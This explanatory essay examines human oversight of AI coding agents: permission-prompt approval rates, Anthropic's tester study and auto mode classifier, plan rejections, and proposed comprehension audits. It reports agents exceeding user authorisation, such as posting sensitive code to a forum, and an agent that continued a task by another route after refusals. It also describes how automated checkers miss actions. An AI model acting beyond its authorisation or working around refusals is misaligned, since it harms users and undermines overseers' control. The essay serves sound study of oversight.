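People who use agents at work may approve dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while participants in laboratory studies review a few tasks. The largest public record of these workplace approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before it runs a command or changes a file and shows a *permission prompt*, which the user accepts or refuses.

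### What users approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic published this figure in August 2026 to justify making auto mode, an automated check that decides on actions in place of the user, the default for most individual and team accounts. The company therefore had a reason to make manual approval look ineffective. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that it is, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

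To find out how often people accept a harmful command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 per cent). The overlap follows from the published totals:

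| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of them. If people behaved the same way when reviewing the commands auto mode let through, they would stop about 5 per cent of them.

Users approve 97 per cent of ordinary prompts and testers approved 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio of a yes is roughly 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.12. If 90 per cent of an agent's proposals are right, then 91 per cent of the approved ones are right. The two rates come from different groups, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. But even if users approved every safe command, the ratio could not exceed 1.16 unless they also refused more of the dangerous ones.

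People did worse in long sessions, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The ratio therefore fell from about 1.17 to 1.02. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. One likely reason is that plans give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval methods and finds that plans and previews of changed code give the user the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show only a raw one-line command.

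The figure for plans shows that people do refuse when they have something they can judge. But it is better evidence that they compare plans with what they want than that they check the agent's reading. A user may reject a plan because the agent has misread her code, because she wants a smaller change, or because she has thought of a new requirement. Anthropic does not report the reasons, or how many of the rejected and accepted plans were wrong, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from the figure. If the solvent maker's agent planned to file under the exemption and start selling in June, she might reject the plan because she wants to sell in March. Her refusal would be useful, but it would not mean that she had checked the exemption.

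Developers give similar reasons for stepping in while an agent works. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or had changed more than the developer requested (51 per cent). The first and third are mainly about what the developer wanted. Judging the second takes technical skill, which a developer may have but the solvent maker lacks.

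### When agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. A Claude model sorted the reasons for stopping, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions themselves.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
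|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
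| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent made nearly half of its stops to offer a choice or clarify a request, and the user can answer most such questions with authority. No category of stop covers checking whether the agent has understood the code, though some requests for approval may have included that. Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it, and those users knew something about the material that the agent did not.

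The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5 to 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The company adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it, the shift may be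 slower or take a different form. If the solvent maker watched her agent read the regulation, she would see few signs that she should interrupt.

### How people decide on requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among those respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

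People pay more attention when an action looks risky. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This is a sensible way to prevent damage, but it doesn't protect against a misreading. An agent can misunderstand a 900-page regulation with read access alone, and permission prompts don't test its understanding. The first prompt the solvent maker sees might be a request to submit the exemption form, which would look routine.

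Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks would record a preference for allowing things she had never considered.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 compared with 43 per cent). Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which may be too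 favourable.

An experiment with people outside the software industry gives a more hopeful result for manual approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

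People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 245 unrequested actions this group faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the person's approval. The group therefore blocked about 40 per cent. The people who reviewed each action themselves blocked 20 percentage points more, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more.

In Yan's test, people who approved every action did slightly better than the automated reviewer and far better than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 decisions and could compare each action with a request they knew. Yan tested a different reviewer on different tasks, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's, but they suggest that people who approve each action do not always fail.

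### Agents that exceed their authority

Asking for permission helps only if the agent recognises when it needs permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and develops them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

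The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1 compared with 19.3 per cent). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5 compared with 17.6 per cent).

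Agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the lower rate, because agents may ask more often in runs where they are already being careful.

The user in these tests was a language model instructed to refuse every unauthorized proposal, so it always had the right answer and was not subject to fatigue. A person who refuses only one dangerous command in seven would provide much less protection. The tests also concern what the user wants, because the user's instruction determines what the agent may do. If an agent asks the solvent maker whether it may file the exemption form and she agrees, filing it is within the agent's authority even if the exemption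 does not apply.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but continued the task another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits behind those refusals. The researchers want tools that let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

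### What an automated check can replace

Auto mode uses a language model to check each action that simpler rules do not already allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, in which a quick first stage blocked anything doubtful and a second stage reasoned about the blocked actions and released those it classified as safe. In tests, this version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

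A pass from this check therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6 (0.996 ÷ 0.17), or about 9 with the lower miss rate from the study of testers. Both ratios are far higher than that for a person clicking through prompts, but they are rough and come from the company that sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands and asks for more independent tests.

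In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. A careful user could correct this kind of mistake because she knows what she meant.

The check cannot replace someone who can verify a reading. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the contents of files, which might contain hidden instructions. It would therefore receive the solvent maker's request for the cheapest lawful route and her agent's attempt to file a form, but not page 612 of the regulation. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the checker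 in OpenAI's Codex also receives shortened versions of what the agent's tools return and can look things up. That might help it detect a misreading, but its purpose is to decide whether an action is permitted.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

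Their argument combines a loss of attention with a loss of skill. Attention can fade within an hour, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's testers, and a break may restore it. Skills fade over months when people no longer do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues support this with research on automation and more recent studies of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This is good evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, which is not quite the same as losing one they already have.

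Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, quick approvals from tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries will make careful review less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers.

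The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that software can do this job instead of tired people. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted, and it caught 800 that people had approved. Making people more alert would have to reduce this kind of error enormously to match the software. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks for matters that need no judgement, so that people can save their attention for the rest.

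The disagreement is about the decisions that people still make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, someone who has not reviewed anything for months will be badly prepared to do so. The solvent maker has no skill at reading regulations, but her lawyer does and could lose it by approving an agent's summaries instead of reading the text. The solvent maker could then lose her best independent check.

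### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether people at companies that use AI for AI research understand the work they approve. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal work would select a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

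The auditors would look for different levels of understanding:

| Subject | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, and the process behind it | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Why the AI model behaves as it does internally | No more than the field generally knows |

Each important aspect would need at least one contributor who could answer for it, but no one would have to know everything. The auditors would also look for evidence that this contributor understood the work when it was approved and had not just studied for the meeting.

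A contribution could pass, pass on condition that the team fills a gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit would be suspended from releasing anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not face discipline, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

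Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A random sample is therefore good at revealing that a company no longer understands much of its own work, but could easily miss one badly understood component.

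Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments by human reviewers per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, both in changes with detectable AI use and in those without. About 80 per cent of the changes without detectable AI use continued to get a formal review, so a company that counted only completed reviews would have missed the decline. Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understood less, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question people directly.

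An audit, like a paraphrase, would measure understanding rather than correctness. It would not reveal how often a team's members approve wrong work, which planted errors would measure more directly. Auditors might also go easy on a company that pays them, and competition might lead companies to weaken the standard. No company has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature.

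If the solvent maker's firm followed the same rule, she would fail her audit, and the filing would have to wait until she or her lawyer could explain the exemption. This would prevent approval without understanding, but it would use up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. More time would be lost as agents took on work that fewer people could explain, and a company would then have to slow down, train its staff or lower the standard.
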